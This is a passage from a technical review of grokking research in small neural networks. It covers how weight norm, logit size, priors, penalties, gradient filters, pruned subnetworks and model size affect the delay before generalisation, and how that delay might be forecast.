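Truong contrasts the late fall in rank with an early rise in synchronisation on addition, but that comparison relies on a version of Sivasankar's paper that has since been replaced. The late fall in rank does not depend on that version, and it is compatible with early circuit growth, since a network can use a circuit long before it has discarded everything else.

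### Measuring progress without knowing the solution

Most progress measures can be calculated only after a network has learned the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers typically analyse the mechanism at the end of training and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not have calculated the restricted loss during the run because they did not yet know which five frequencies the network would use, and another run may use different ones. They acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and cannot predict when a network will grok, which limits their use as early warnings.

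Sivasankar's measure requires only the right order for the answers, not the frequencies. The refitted readout in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* needs only training data to fit and unseen examples to check, although the paper added a filter for waves when it tested a transformer.

*Two Speeds of Learning* lists other measures that can be computed without knowing the solution. One, local complexity, measures how densely a network divides its input space into regions where its output is linear. It needs tuning for each network design and works only with neurons like ReLU, whose response is made of straight lines. Another, Merrill and colleagues' effective sparsity, changed at the same time as test performance on parity, so it gave no early sign of generalisation.

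### Why parity might look sudden

The difference between the addition and parity results could come from the task, the measurement or the network. The task alone probably doesn't explain it, because Barak and colleagues found gradual progress on parity.

The choice of measurement probably matters more. Merrill and colleagues tracked each neuron's norm, which can stay the same while its weights shift to the relevant bits. A neuron with 40 weights of 0.1 has a norm of 0.63. If its only nonzero weights were 0.365 on each of the three relevant bits, its norm would still be 0.63. They also measured how often the sparse subnetwork and the full network gave the same answers, but agreement depends only on the sign of each output. A useful signal could grow for a long time before it changed any signs.

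Neuron norms can also appear to grow late in networks trained on addition. Wang and colleagues found that the norms of the most wave-like neurons grew as accuracy improved, not well beforehand. In Sager and colleagues' networks, the outgoing weights became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay, but the values at the start and end of the delay don't show whether this happened early or late.

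Whether the generalising circuit grows before test accuracy rises could still depend on the network and how it is trained. Merrill and colleagues used plain gradient descent with the hinge loss, whose vanishing gradients might have nearly stopped the sparse subnetwork from growing during the plateau. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW and the softmax loss.

One could settle this by repeating Merrill and colleagues' runs and calculating, at each checkpoint, the average of

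output × x₁ × x₂ × x₃

over many new strings, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the relevant bits. This average isolates the part of the output that follows the rule, much as the restricted loss isolates the key waves. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a similar split for a task whose answers form a checkerboard. The 100 test strings in the original experiment would be too few, because chance alone would produce averages of about a tenth of the output's typical size. With 10,000 strings, that falls to a hundredth.

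Computing the same average for other triples of bits would provide a baseline. If the average for the true triple rose above this baseline early in the plateau and kept growing, the apparent switch would be an effect of the measurement. If it stayed at the baseline until just before test accuracy jumped, the generalising circuit really would grow late on parity under these training settings.

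## Which interventions change the delay?

During the plateau in many runs, the weight norm falls, the waves of the generalising circuit strengthen and the memorising circuit fades, all within the same few thousand steps. We cannot tell from this timing which change causes the others, because weight decay could be driving all three. To find a cause, we have to alter one factor, keep the starting weights and training data the same, and see whether the delay changes.

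It is hard to change only one factor. For example, raising Adam's ε removed slingshots but also shrank every late step. Experiments therefore need to control for an intervention's side effects. Some of the best-known speed-ups look different when tested with such a control.

### Holding the weight norm in place

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Without intervention, it generalised when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the runs, but once the network had fitted its training data, they rescaled all the weights by a common factor after every step to hold the norm at a set multiple of 54.6. The table gives the median time to 90% test accuracy over 16 seeds.

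| Multiple of the usual norm | Held norm | Steps at a learning rate of 0.001 | Steps at a learning rate of 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at all four norms, but the time they took grew steeply. Truong and colleagues fit it with

time to generalise ∝ exp(αρ),

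where ρ is the multiple of the usual norm and α is about 7.5. The exponent was similar for four moduli between 41 and 71, ranging from 7.1 to 7.9.

Truong and colleagues report in their summary that the norm changes the time about 19-fold, a figure that covers the table's full range of norms, from 0.85 to 1.30. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the formula gives a ratio of exp(7.5 × 0.3), or 9.5, and the measured ratio is 9.0. Over the full range, the formula would give 29, but the growth slows at the top. A few of the slowest runs had not finished by step 30,000, so 19 is a slight underestimate. Truong and colleagues put the effect of the learning rate at about twofold, although in the table it varies from 1.7-fold to 3.2-fold.

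These results would not have appeared in short runs. At a learning rate of 0.001, no network held at 1.30 times the usual norm generalised before step 20,000, and the team had concluded in an earlier report that a high norm prevents grokking.

Changing the weight norm once affects the median time much less than keeping it changed. When the team rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, and then let training continue, the median time varied by a factor of only 1.2. It varied by a factor of 7.3 when they held the norm at values in a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15 times the usual norm. After a single rescaling, training soon returns the norm to its usual path.

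Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, swapped weight norms between networks that had started from different seeds and had not yet generalised, and found a similarly weak effect. When a network received its partner's norm, its delay moved only about 30% of the way towards its partner's. Swapping the direction of the weights changed which frequencies the final circuit used. In all 40 swaps, the circuit ended up closer to that of the network that had supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle had no such effect.

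The clamp almost exactly cancels weight decay, so these networks generalised with practically no pressure towards a smaller norm. This result is compatible with the efficiency theory, because a network with a fixed norm can keep lowering its softmax loss only by becoming more efficient, but the theory does not predict the exponential.

### The norm acts mostly through the logits

Scaling up the weights also scales up the logits, so the clamp changes both. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separates the two effects by dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the loss, which changes the logits without changing the weight norm. The results below are medians over 12 seeds for addition modulo 59. Logit size is the average length of the logit vector after the division, measured when the network generalised.

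| Multiple of the usual norm | Temperature | Logit size | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Restoring the logits to their original size removed 83% of the extra delay, and 89% for addition modulo 97. The networks fitted their training data by about step 200 in every row, so the higher temperature did not speed up all of training.

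Comparing runs with equal logits leads to the same conclusion. At a logit size of 19.6, networks took 2,125 steps at the usual norm and 2,475 at 1.10 times that norm. With the temperature left at 1, the same increase in norm raised the time from 3,675 steps to 8,888.

The likely reason is saturation. The softmax gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as the margin grows, which could also explain the exponential in the clamp results. Adam partly makes up for small gradients, though, so this argument is not a derivation. With squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, raising the norm by 15% multiplied the time by 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the softmax loss. Truong does not explain how the norm affects the time under squared error.

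The evidence from transformers is mixed. At the raised norm, a temperature of 1.7 cut the time from 16,112 steps to 3,462, much as in the simpler network. But at a temperature of 1, transformers with the raised norm took 13 times as long to generalise as those with the usual norm, even though their logits were smaller when they did (165 against 208). Logit size at generalisation is therefore a poor guide to the delay in transformers, and Truong does not calculate a percentage for them.

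Rounding errors complicate the results at the highest norms. At 1.25 times the usual norm, networks trained in float32 generalised around step 25,000, but those trained in float64 had not generalised by step 60,000. At 1.15 times, the precision made little difference. Rounding may therefore partly explain why the delay grew more slowly at the highest norms in the original clamp results. With more precise arithmetic, networks held at such norms might take far longer to generalise, or never do so.

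Layer normalisation breaks the link between norm and logits, because the size of the weights before it hardly affects the output. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalisation, Truong and colleagues found that clamping any one group of weights changed the grokking time by a factor of only about two. Without layer normalisation, the exponent relating this time to the norm was 15.45, about twice that of the simpler network, and the time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times.

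*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* also found that large logits slow generalisation. Its transformers rescale their hidden vectors to length 1. If each answer's weights in the last layer also have length 1, every logit is a cosine multiplied by a fixed constant. On average, networks took 580 to 820 epochs to generalise with constants from 1 to 10, and 5,480 with a constant of 50.

In four comparisons with weight decay, networks took 8 to 37 times as long on average to generalise without rescaling. But none of the 20 networks with rescaled hidden vectors generalised when they lacked both weight decay and a normalised last layer, and many networks generalised without any rescaling. Because rescaling also changes the size of the logits, we cannot tell from the study whether geometry or logit size was responsible.

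### Steering a network towards particular features

If the delay is the time a network needs to form suitable features, pushing the network towards those features should shorten it. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tested this with a transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. An extra term in the loss, which Howe calls a prior, pulled together the hidden representations of training examples in the same group and pushed apart those in different groups. The main experiments differed only in the grouping. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) added two more groupings.

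| Examples in the same group | Generalised within 50,000 epochs | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 10 of 10 | – |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times with the strongest prior |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 | None |
| Same two numbers in the opposite order | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times |
| Same tens for a and same tens for b | 1 of 15 | – |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but a network can represent it with the same waves. Grouping by tens puts 37 + 52 with 31 + 58, and those waves cannot easily represent that grouping. This suggests that a network can still generalise after being given a prior if the prior requires features that the solution can use.

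The experiment is weaker evidence that the delay is the time needed to form those features. With the correct grouping, by a + b, 8 of 30 runs failed, whereas all ten ordinary networks succeeded. With the two weaker priors, the median run was slower than an ordinary one. The best run generalised at epoch 2,000, compared with 5,500 for the same seed without a prior. Random groups also give the network a second set of facts to memorise, so their failure may be due more to a harmful loss term than to anything that happens in ordinary training.

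The correct prior also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To test whether the norm explained the results, Howe forced 15 ordinary networks to follow the same norms step by step, and none generalised. The higher norm therefore did not explain why the prior helped, and networks with the prior could generalise at norms that prevented ordinary networks from doing so.

Clamping the norm at 45 while using the correct prior produced a much larger gain. All ten networks generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. Howe later applied the clamp without a prior, and ordinary networks were just as fast at the best norm, so the speed-up came from the clamp rather than the prior.

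The prior instead made the networks less sensitive to the norm. Each extra 10 units of norm slowed ordinary networks 31-fold, but those with the prior only 1.22-fold. Both estimates rest on three seeds per norm. The 31-fold figure is a lower bound, because at high norms no ordinary network generalised before training ended.

The prior that grouped swapped pairs used only the fact that order does not matter, and no information about the answers. Combined with the clamp, it gave a median 17-fold speed-up over five runs.

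A prior did not have to be applied throughout training to shorten the delay. When Howe used the correct grouping only for the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. Using it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1 times, and using it throughout gave 1.25 times, with two networks failing to generalise. The benefit of using the prior early fits the evidence that the generalising circuit starts to grow long before test accuracy rises.

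### Penalties that favour other properties

Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* replaced weight decay with either an L1 penalty or a nuclear norm penalty. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours solutions in which many weights are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a weight matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions) and favours low-rank matrices, which have few non-zero singular values. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the L1 penalty, the network generalised even though its ordinary weight norm rose.

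The paper proves that the second phase of training takes a number of steps proportional to

1 / (learning rate × penalty strength),

under certain conditions on the loss. This phase ends in generalisation only if the penalty favours a property that the right solution has.

In one experiment, a model had to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums. The learning rate was 0.1 and the L1 strength was 0.00001. Once the model fitted the sums, the L1 penalty pulled each number towards zero by the product of these two values, a millionth per step. A number that should be zero but was 0.1 would therefore take about 100,000 steps to disappear if nothing opposed the penalty. The delay also appeared in a version that restored a perfect fit after every step, so it did not depend on how long the model took to fit the data.

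Weight decay fails on this problem. With large initial values, it can produce a late and sudden change in test error, but the model settles on the smallest-norm solution, which is not the sparse one. This has been called "grokking without understanding".

### Clock, gate or by-product?

The clamped networks, Howe's networks with priors and those with an L1 penalty all generalised at norms well above the usual one, or while the norm was rising. These results count against the idea that a network must reach a particular norm before it can generalise.

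Holding the weight norm fixed changed the delay ninefold, so the norm is not merely a by-product of training. However, it sets the delay only under certain conditions. Its effect is strong with the softmax loss and no layer normalisation, where it acts largely through the logits, and a suitable prior almost removes the effect. When weight decay is free to shrink the norm, the logarithmic delay law roughly describes the length of the delay.

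On sparse parity, clamping the norm at a high value delayed generalisation about as much as weakening weight decay did. On modular addition, clamping produced high-norm states that were slow to generalise and that no strength of weight decay produced. Truong and colleagues suggest that parity has solutions at many norms, while the solutions to addition all have nearly the same norm.

The norm is also an unreliable predictor after an intervention. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe found that it was no longer useful as an early warning in runs where the intervention had broken its usual link to generalisation.

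### Amplifying slow gradients

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treat each weight's gradient as a signal that varies from step to step. They propose that its fast changes lead to memorisation and its slow ones to generalisation, and they amplify the slow ones by replacing the gradient g with

g + λ × (average of the last w gradients).

With their best settings, λ = 5 and w = 100, a gradient that stays constant for 100 steps becomes six times larger. One that changes sign at every step averages to zero, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Under Adam, the filter changes the balance between slow and fast components more than the size of the steps. A second version uses a running average and needs about 50 times less memory.

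The main test was multiplication modulo 97.

| Training method | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 39,890 | – |
| Filter throughout | 2,940 | 13.6 times |
| Filter from step 500 | 1,920 | 20.8 times |
| Filter with a weight decay of 0.01 | About 790 | 50.5 times |
| Slow part alone from step 500 | Did not converge | – |

The reported speedup of more than 50 times therefore depends on both the filter and weight decay, since the same weight decay without the filter made training unstable. Lee and colleagues also chose λ and w from 28 combinations on this same task, so the result is close to a best case. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so the speedup in running time was about 20 times.

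Howe measured a much smaller gain. On addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1, all five networks with Grokfast generalised, but only 1.2 to 2.3 times sooner than the same seeds without it. Howe did not tune the filter for this task, and the comparison runs already had strong weight decay, which may account for much of the difference. Combining Grokfast with the correct prior stopped all ten networks from generalising in time. With the filter at a tenth of that strength, five of ten generalised in time.

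*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compared Grokfast with two other methods on four tasks, including modular addition and sparse parity. Its own method, GrokAlign, gave the largest speed-up.

Grokfast, which amplifies the slow-varying part of the gradient, can shorten the delay, but it is unclear why. Training on the slow part alone fails, so the fast part is not just harmful noise. A useful control would amplify the fast part by the same amount. If that also sped up generalisation, the division into memorising and generalising frequencies would be wrong.

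### Does one subnetwork hold another back?

The experiments on "grokking tickets" come closest to testing the competition that Merrill and colleagues describe. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a dense network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised. They then deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained this subnetwork, the "ticket". Its test accuracy rose at almost the same time as its training accuracy. Tickets taken from the dense network before epoch 25,000, when it had not yet fully generalised, did not fully generalise either.

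A ticket has fewer weights and a smaller norm than the dense network, and either difference might explain why it generalises sooner. To test the effect of the norm, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the starting weights of dense networks to match the ticket's norm. These networks still took much longer to generalise than the ticket. However, the norms matched only at the start, and a single rescaling has little effect on the delay. A better control would hold the dense network to the ticket's norm at every step, as Howe did with the priors.

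The control for sparsity is more convincing. The team used standard methods to prune other networks to the same number of weights before training, and none of these networks generalised sooner than the dense one. The delay therefore depends on which weights remain as well as how many.

Even so, choosing which weights to keep uses information from a finished run. A network that starts with the right connections has less to learn, so the speed-up does not show that the deleted weights slowed learning.

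In another experiment, the team started from a network that had memorised its training data and froze its weights. A procedure called edge-popup gave each weight a score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent on the training data and kept only the highest-scoring weights. Test accuracy reached 92% by epoch 2,000, although the remaining weights had not changed. Ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% by epoch 1,400.

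A memorising network contains a subnetwork that largely follows the rule. Earlier work found that even untrained networks contain subnetworks that perform well, so this does not show that the network had already started to learn the rule. Edge-popup removes memorising connections and selects generalising ones at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects.

None of these interventions changes the memorising part alone and then measures how fast the generalising part grows. Ungrokking doesn't isolate the memorising part either, because removing data changes what both circuits have to fit. On sparse parity, one could keep the dense neurons large by switching off weight decay for them alone. On addition, where the two circuits can share neurons, one could use Liu and Lu's filter to separate the rule's waves from the rest of the weights, then weaken only the rest during the plateau.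 This would raise the training loss, so control runs would need a similar rise from another source, such as a higher temperature. If the waves grew faster only when the memorised part was weakened, that would be direct evidence of competition.

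## Speed against efficiency: how model size decides whether there is a delay

A network's size can decide whether it shows a delay. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. Small ones could learn to answer the training and test questions together, while larger ones fitted the training questions first. They argue that a delay appears when a network can memorise its data sooner than it can learn the rule. Under the efficiency theory, the size of the weights each circuit needs also matters. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the network grokked only if the generalising circuit was slower to learn than the memorising one and could produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

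### Timing memorisation and generalisation separately

Song and Ye used two-layer transformers with one attention head and widths from 10 to 1,000. The width is the length of the vectors that carry information through the network. They trained on half the division table for ten primes between 97 and 139, for at most 5,000 epochs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and ten seeds per width.

The generalisation time is the number of epochs to 99% test accuracy on division. The memorisation time is the number of epochs to 99% training accuracy for the same networks trained on random strings of symbols with random answers, which follow no rule, so the networks can only memorise them. The random answers contained as much information as those in the division training set. Both times are averages over the seeds that finished.

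The delay for each model size is the smallest among the ten seeds, so a size counts as grokking consistently only if every seed has a delay of at least one epoch.

### Memorisation time depends on how full the network is

To estimate how much a network can store, Song and Ye adapted a method from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* Each random example adds

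log₂ V + log₂(probability of the right answer)

bits to the total, where V is the number of symbols, p + 2. For p = 113, a network that guesses evenly stores 0 bits per example, and one that is certain of the right answer stores 6.85. They enlarged the random dataset to find the most that each network could store. This maximum rose by 0.785 bits for every extra parameter (adjustable number) in the network.

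Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly zeroes 20% of the signals in part of the network during training. These may each account for part of the difference between the two estimates. Song and Ye also measured capacity only in networks with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, then applied their figure to much larger ones.

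Memorisation time closely followed a single formula across primes and sizes:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 × f) epochs,

where f is the information in the training answers divided by the network's capacity. For p = 113, half the table is 6,328 pairs, or about 43,300 bits. A network with 150,000 parameters can store about 118,000 bits, so f is 0.37 and the formula gives roughly 720 epochs. With 500,000 parameters, f is 0.11 and the time falls to 41 epochs. This fits an earlier finding in *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) that larger language models need fewer passes through a text to memorise most of it.

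The capacity estimate does not affect these times, because a higher estimate would lower f and raise the fitted exponent by the same factor. The times depend only on the number of data bits per parameter.

Separate runs with p = 113 agree with the formula except when the network is nearly too small. At width 216 the formula predicts 18 epochs, and two runs averaged 17. At width 64 it predicts about 800, and two runs averaged 814. But at width 56 it predicts about 2,700, and the two runs took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs when given a longer limit. The fit had left out about a quarter of the runs because they did not finish within 5,000 epochs, which probably explains why the formula underestimates the slowest cases.

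### Where a consistent delay begins

A network large enough to memorise its training data does not always show a delay. For p = 113, a network has enough capacity to memorise the training answers at about 55,000 parameters, but the delay appears consistently only from roughly 140,000. Between those sizes, at least one seed learned the rule without fitting the training data first.

Memorisation time and generalisation time both fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls faster, so the two curves cross. Across the ten primes, the network size at the crossing and the size at which a consistent delay began had a rank correlation of 0.99. The crossing also predicted the onset better than either the prime or the capacity estimate alone. However, the delay began earlier than predicted, typically at a size 32% below the crossing.

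That offset varied with the training settings. The onset was about 60% below the crossing at a weight decay of 0.3, and also for modular addition and multiplication at the usual settings. For those two tasks, adding the crossing to a prediction based on the prime and the task did not detectably improve the prediction. Part of the correlation is also expected, because the generalisation time and the delay are both measured from the same test-accuracy curve.

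The delays near the onset are short. For p = 113 and a width of 64, the smallest delay among ten seeds was three epochs, or about 40 steps. A network with a width of 128 fitted its training data by epoch 55 and generalised by epoch 95, a delay of about 520 steps. Song and Ye are therefore mostly locating the point where training and test accuracy first separate. This leaves open whether the same competition determines the length of delays of 10,000 steps.

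### Why random labels are an imperfect stand-in

Memorisation time changes so steeply with size that an offset of 32% in size corresponds to a large error in time. At width 64 with p = 113, memorising random labels took 814 epochs, while Song and Ye's fitted law for generalisation gives about 180. A network that learns the rule more than four times faster than it memorises should have no delay. But all ten seeds fitted the division training set before they generalised, so they must have fitted the real answers much faster than random ones.

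A likely reason is that a half-learned rule already helps with the training questions. Lee and No (2026) found evidence of this on another task in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*. Their transformer reads two five-letter strings and fills in a 6 × 6 table of scores for aligning them. They added four random bits to the end of each answer. With small datasets, the network learned the table and the random bits at similar speeds. With larger ones, it fitted the whole table before the four bits, although the table is much longer.

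While the model was learning the rule, its training accuracy on the table roughly equalled its test accuracy plus its accuracy on the random bits. According to So and colleagues, this suggests that rule learning and memorisation both contributed to the fit. In some ranges, the model even fitted the training set faster when it had more examples. Song and Ye acknowledge that their framework does not account for such an interaction.

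Liu and Lu found the opposite difference when they randomised some of the labels in modular addition. At the start of training, networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones. Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels receive a larger signal per example when each training step uses the whole dataset, as theirs did. Batch size also matters in Song and Ye's setting. In a separate analysis, the exponent in the memorisation law fell from 17.6 with batches of 512 to 7.2 with the whole dataset. So the bias from using random labels could differ between training methods.

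Dropout also complicates the comparison. Song and Ye scored training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but test accuracy afterwards with dropout off. When they also turned dropout off to score the random-label runs, memorisation appeared 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest change in narrow networks. Faster memorisation would move the crossing to a smaller size, which could account for some of the offset. Some of the small networks that seemed to generalise at once may also have fitted their training data earlier than the scoring showed. Repeating the main runs without dropout would show how much it affected these results.

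### A predicted limit near p = 168

A larger prime means a larger table, so memorisation takes longer and fewer network sizes show a consistent delay. Song and Ye extrapolated both laws and predicted that no network size would grok consistently above p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). In their formulas, memorisation time levels off at a few epochs in very large networks, while generalisation time keeps falling in proportion to parameters^(−1.11). For a large enough prime, memorisation is not faster than generalisation at any network size.

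They then trained on larger primes. Three model sizes at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191 still had a delay in all ten seeds. None did at 193, 197 or 199, with 19 sizes tested at each of the last two. The region where every seed has a delay shrinks as predicted, but the evidence for the proposed reason is weak.

When the team measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the average times crossed at all six, although the fitted laws predicted they would not. The prediction also depends on which memorisation fit is used. Song and Ye used a second fit that left out networks with f below 0.22, although the predicted limit lies at f ≈ 0.07. With the formula for the full range, the same calculation gives a limit of about 117. This is clearly too low, because all ten original primes, which went up to 139, had model sizes with a consistent delay.

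The law for generalisation time may not extend to large networks either. It implies that doubling the width makes generalisation almost five times faster. In four single-seed runs at widths from 64 to 512, each doubling cut the time by only about 8% on average. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also found a weak effect in a different type of network, where doubling the width made generalisation 1.2 times faster.

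The classification also depends on taking the minimum delay over seeds. At p = 197 and a width of 316, the first five seeds all had delays of one or two epochs, so this size would have counted as consistent grokking. Two of the next five had no delay, which reversed the classification. With enough seeds, even a rare exception removes a size from the region. An average delay would be less sensitive, but Song and Ye could not use it to locate the onset in the main experiment because some small networks never finished.

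Truong and colleagues also found shorter delays at larger primes but attributed them to a smaller fall in the weight norm. Song and Ye restored a consistent delay at p = 197 by training on 40% of the table or less. Their result shows that a delay can still occur at a large prime, but it does little to distinguish the two explanations, because training on less data usually lengthens the delay whatever its cause.

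### Speed alone does not make a network switch

Earlier researchers had used differences in learning speed to explain double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again as training continues. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) extended this idea to grokking. The paper models a network as a set of patterns, which are different ways of getting examples right. The share of training examples that each pattern handles follows an S-shaped curve over time. Each pattern has its own learning speed, maximum share and score for how well it generalises.

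In this model, differences in learning speed alone cannot explain how test accuracy reaches 100%. Suppose the model has two patterns that have both learned to handle every training example, a fast one that never generalises and a slow one that always does. The model averages their ability to generalise, so test accuracy stops at 50%. To reach 100%, Davies and colleagues add a "preferred" pattern, which takes precedence over the others on every example it can handle. This preference plays the role of efficiency in Varma and colleagues' theory, but the model does not explain where it comes from.

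Davies and colleagues also proposed that making a network larger has much the same effect as training it longer. On division modulo 97, the test loss first fell as they increased the width, then rose around the size at which networks could fit the training data, and fell again in still larger networks. They call this model-wise grokking. Song and Ye saw no middle range of sizes at which networks memorised without generalising. Weight decay may explain the difference, since Davies and colleagues used 0.00001, while Song and Ye used 1 in their main runs.

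### When a network is too small to memorise everything

Huang and colleagues varied both network size and the amount of data on addition modulo 113, and explained the results by circuit competition. Larger networks can memorise more examples but need fewer examples before they prefer the rule. These two limits divide the combinations of size and data into four outcomes:

| Amount of training data | Outcome |
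|---|---|
| More than the network can memorise | It memorises part of the data, then training and test accuracy rise together ("progression") |
| Little enough to memorise, and too little to favour the rule | It memorises and does not generalise |
| Little enough to memorise, and enough to favour the rule | It memorises, then generalises late |
| Close to the point where the two circuits cost the same | It generalises partly |

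In progression, the network learns the rule because it cannot lower its training loss enough by memorising. Its weight norm rises as it generalises, whereas in the team's grokking runs it fell. A transformer of width 8 trained on 3,000 pairs behaved this way, but only with some seeds. Something similar may happen in Song and Ye's smallest successful networks. For several primes, these networks learned both the training and held-out sets almost perfectly, with slightly too few parameters to store the training answers.

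The framework predicts that increasing a network's size can lower test accuracy before raising it. With 2,600 pairs, test accuracy first rose with width, fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and rose again in larger networks. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, it improved steadily with width. At 3,000 pairs, the dip was deeper on a harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113, as the team had predicted.

The relation between size and data may not hold for other tasks. On film reviews, *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* found that larger networks needed more data to generalise. Those networks started with weights ten times the usual size, so the difference could come from the starting weights, the task or both.

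Huang and colleagues also mixed 3,000 addition pairs with at least as many subtraction pairs that had random answers. Substantial test accuracy on addition then appeared only in networks about 1,570 times larger than those that sufficed for addition alone. If memorisation and generalisation simply raced each other, the subtraction pairs should have slowed memorisation and left the time to learn addition unchanged. The team argues that a network must keep memorising when part of its data has no rule, and that only a very large one has enough parameters left over to learn addition. Giving the two kinds of data separate parameters reduced the size needed, which supports the idea that the two tasks interfere with each other.

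### Where speed and efficiency make different predictions

Speed concerns which solution a network finds first, and efficiency concerns which one it keeps.

| Change | Prediction from speed alone | Prediction from efficiency alone | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge a network that has ample data | A delay appears once memorising is faster | None about a delay | A delay appears | Song and Ye |
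| Remove most of the data after the network has learned the rule | It keeps the rule | It returns to memorising | It returns to memorising | Varma and colleagues |
| Train a mid-sized network on too little data | It generalises late | It keeps the memorised answers | No generalisation at widths 24 to 40 | Huang and colleagues |

We can learn little about efficiency from Song and Ye's experiments because nearly all their networks learned the rule. Of the 17,360 runs in their largest comparison, only one had fitted the training data but not generalised when training stopped. Training on half the table was evidently enough to favour the rule at every model size, so speed could affect only whether the networks memorised first.

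Their runs without weight decay are harder to explain with the efficiency theory. For two of the six primes tested, they found a model size at which every seed generalised after a delay, although nothing penalised large weights directly. Dropout was still on and may have favoured the rule in another way. Something must favour the rule for the plateau to end, but it need not be weight decay.

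## How well can the delay be forecast?

An engineer whose network is on the plateau may want to know whether it will ever generalise, whether the transition is close, or at which step it will happen. A method that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. The spectral signature of Notsawo and colleagues concerns only whether a run will grok. Most of the signals researchers have proposed since are meant to help predict the timing.

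### What counts as a good warning

A warning's lead time, the number of steps between the warning and the event it warns of, means little without a false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate requires runs that never generalise. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever training accuracy reaches 99%. It would precede every case of delayed generalisation, and in Power and colleagues' division run its lead time would be nearly a million steps. But it would also go off in every network that memorises its data and never generalises, so an engineer couldn't use it to predict whether a network that has fitted its training data will later generalise.

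Howe turns these requirements into a scoring procedure. A forecaster uses only the log up to the current step and may raise one alarm. An alarm after the event counts as zero lead time, and raising no alarm in a run that generalises counts as a miss. The experimenter chooses the thresholds on one set of runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and tests them on another. Each set must include at least five runs in which the event never happens. Five is still very few, because a forecaster with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would raise no alarms in all five about one time in twenty.

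The kind of negative run matters too. Some negative runs would have generalised with more steps, so an alarm on one of them may be right. Others have settled on a structure that does not generalise. The clearest negatives are runs in which the experimenter made the ability impossible to learn, for instance by removing the data it depends on.

Howe also requires two scores for timing: how well the warnings rank the runs from earliest to latest event, and how far ahead of the events they come. A rule that detects each event just as it happens would rank the runs perfectly but leave no time to act.

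### Curvature of the loss

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* bases its alarm on curvature. The measurement uses two small batches of training examples, A and B. One takes a gradient step on A and then one on B, returns to the starting weights, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. If the loss had no curvature, both routes would end at the same weights. The signal, called the commutator defect, is

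distance between the two end points / (length of the step on A × length of the step on B),

where both lengths refer to steps from the starting weights.

Consider a single weight w = 1, with loss 2w² on A and ½(w − 3)² on B, and a learning rate of 0.1. A step on A followed by a step on B moves the weight from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.84. The reverse order moves it to 1.2 and then to 0.72. The end points are 0.12 apart and the first steps have lengths 0.4 and 0.2, so the defect is 0.12/(0.4 × 0.2) = 1.5. If both gradients were half as large and the curvature stayed the same, the defect would double. The defect can therefore rise because gradients have shrunk, as they do when a network fits its training data.

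The alarm goes off when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. The paper tested it, always with a weight decay of 1, on turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions and on tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the command task, the alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of the 12 networks that grokked. On the bracket task, the list of runs shows that it went off 200 to 65,000 steps ahead in all 15 that grokked, although the text gives the number as 14.

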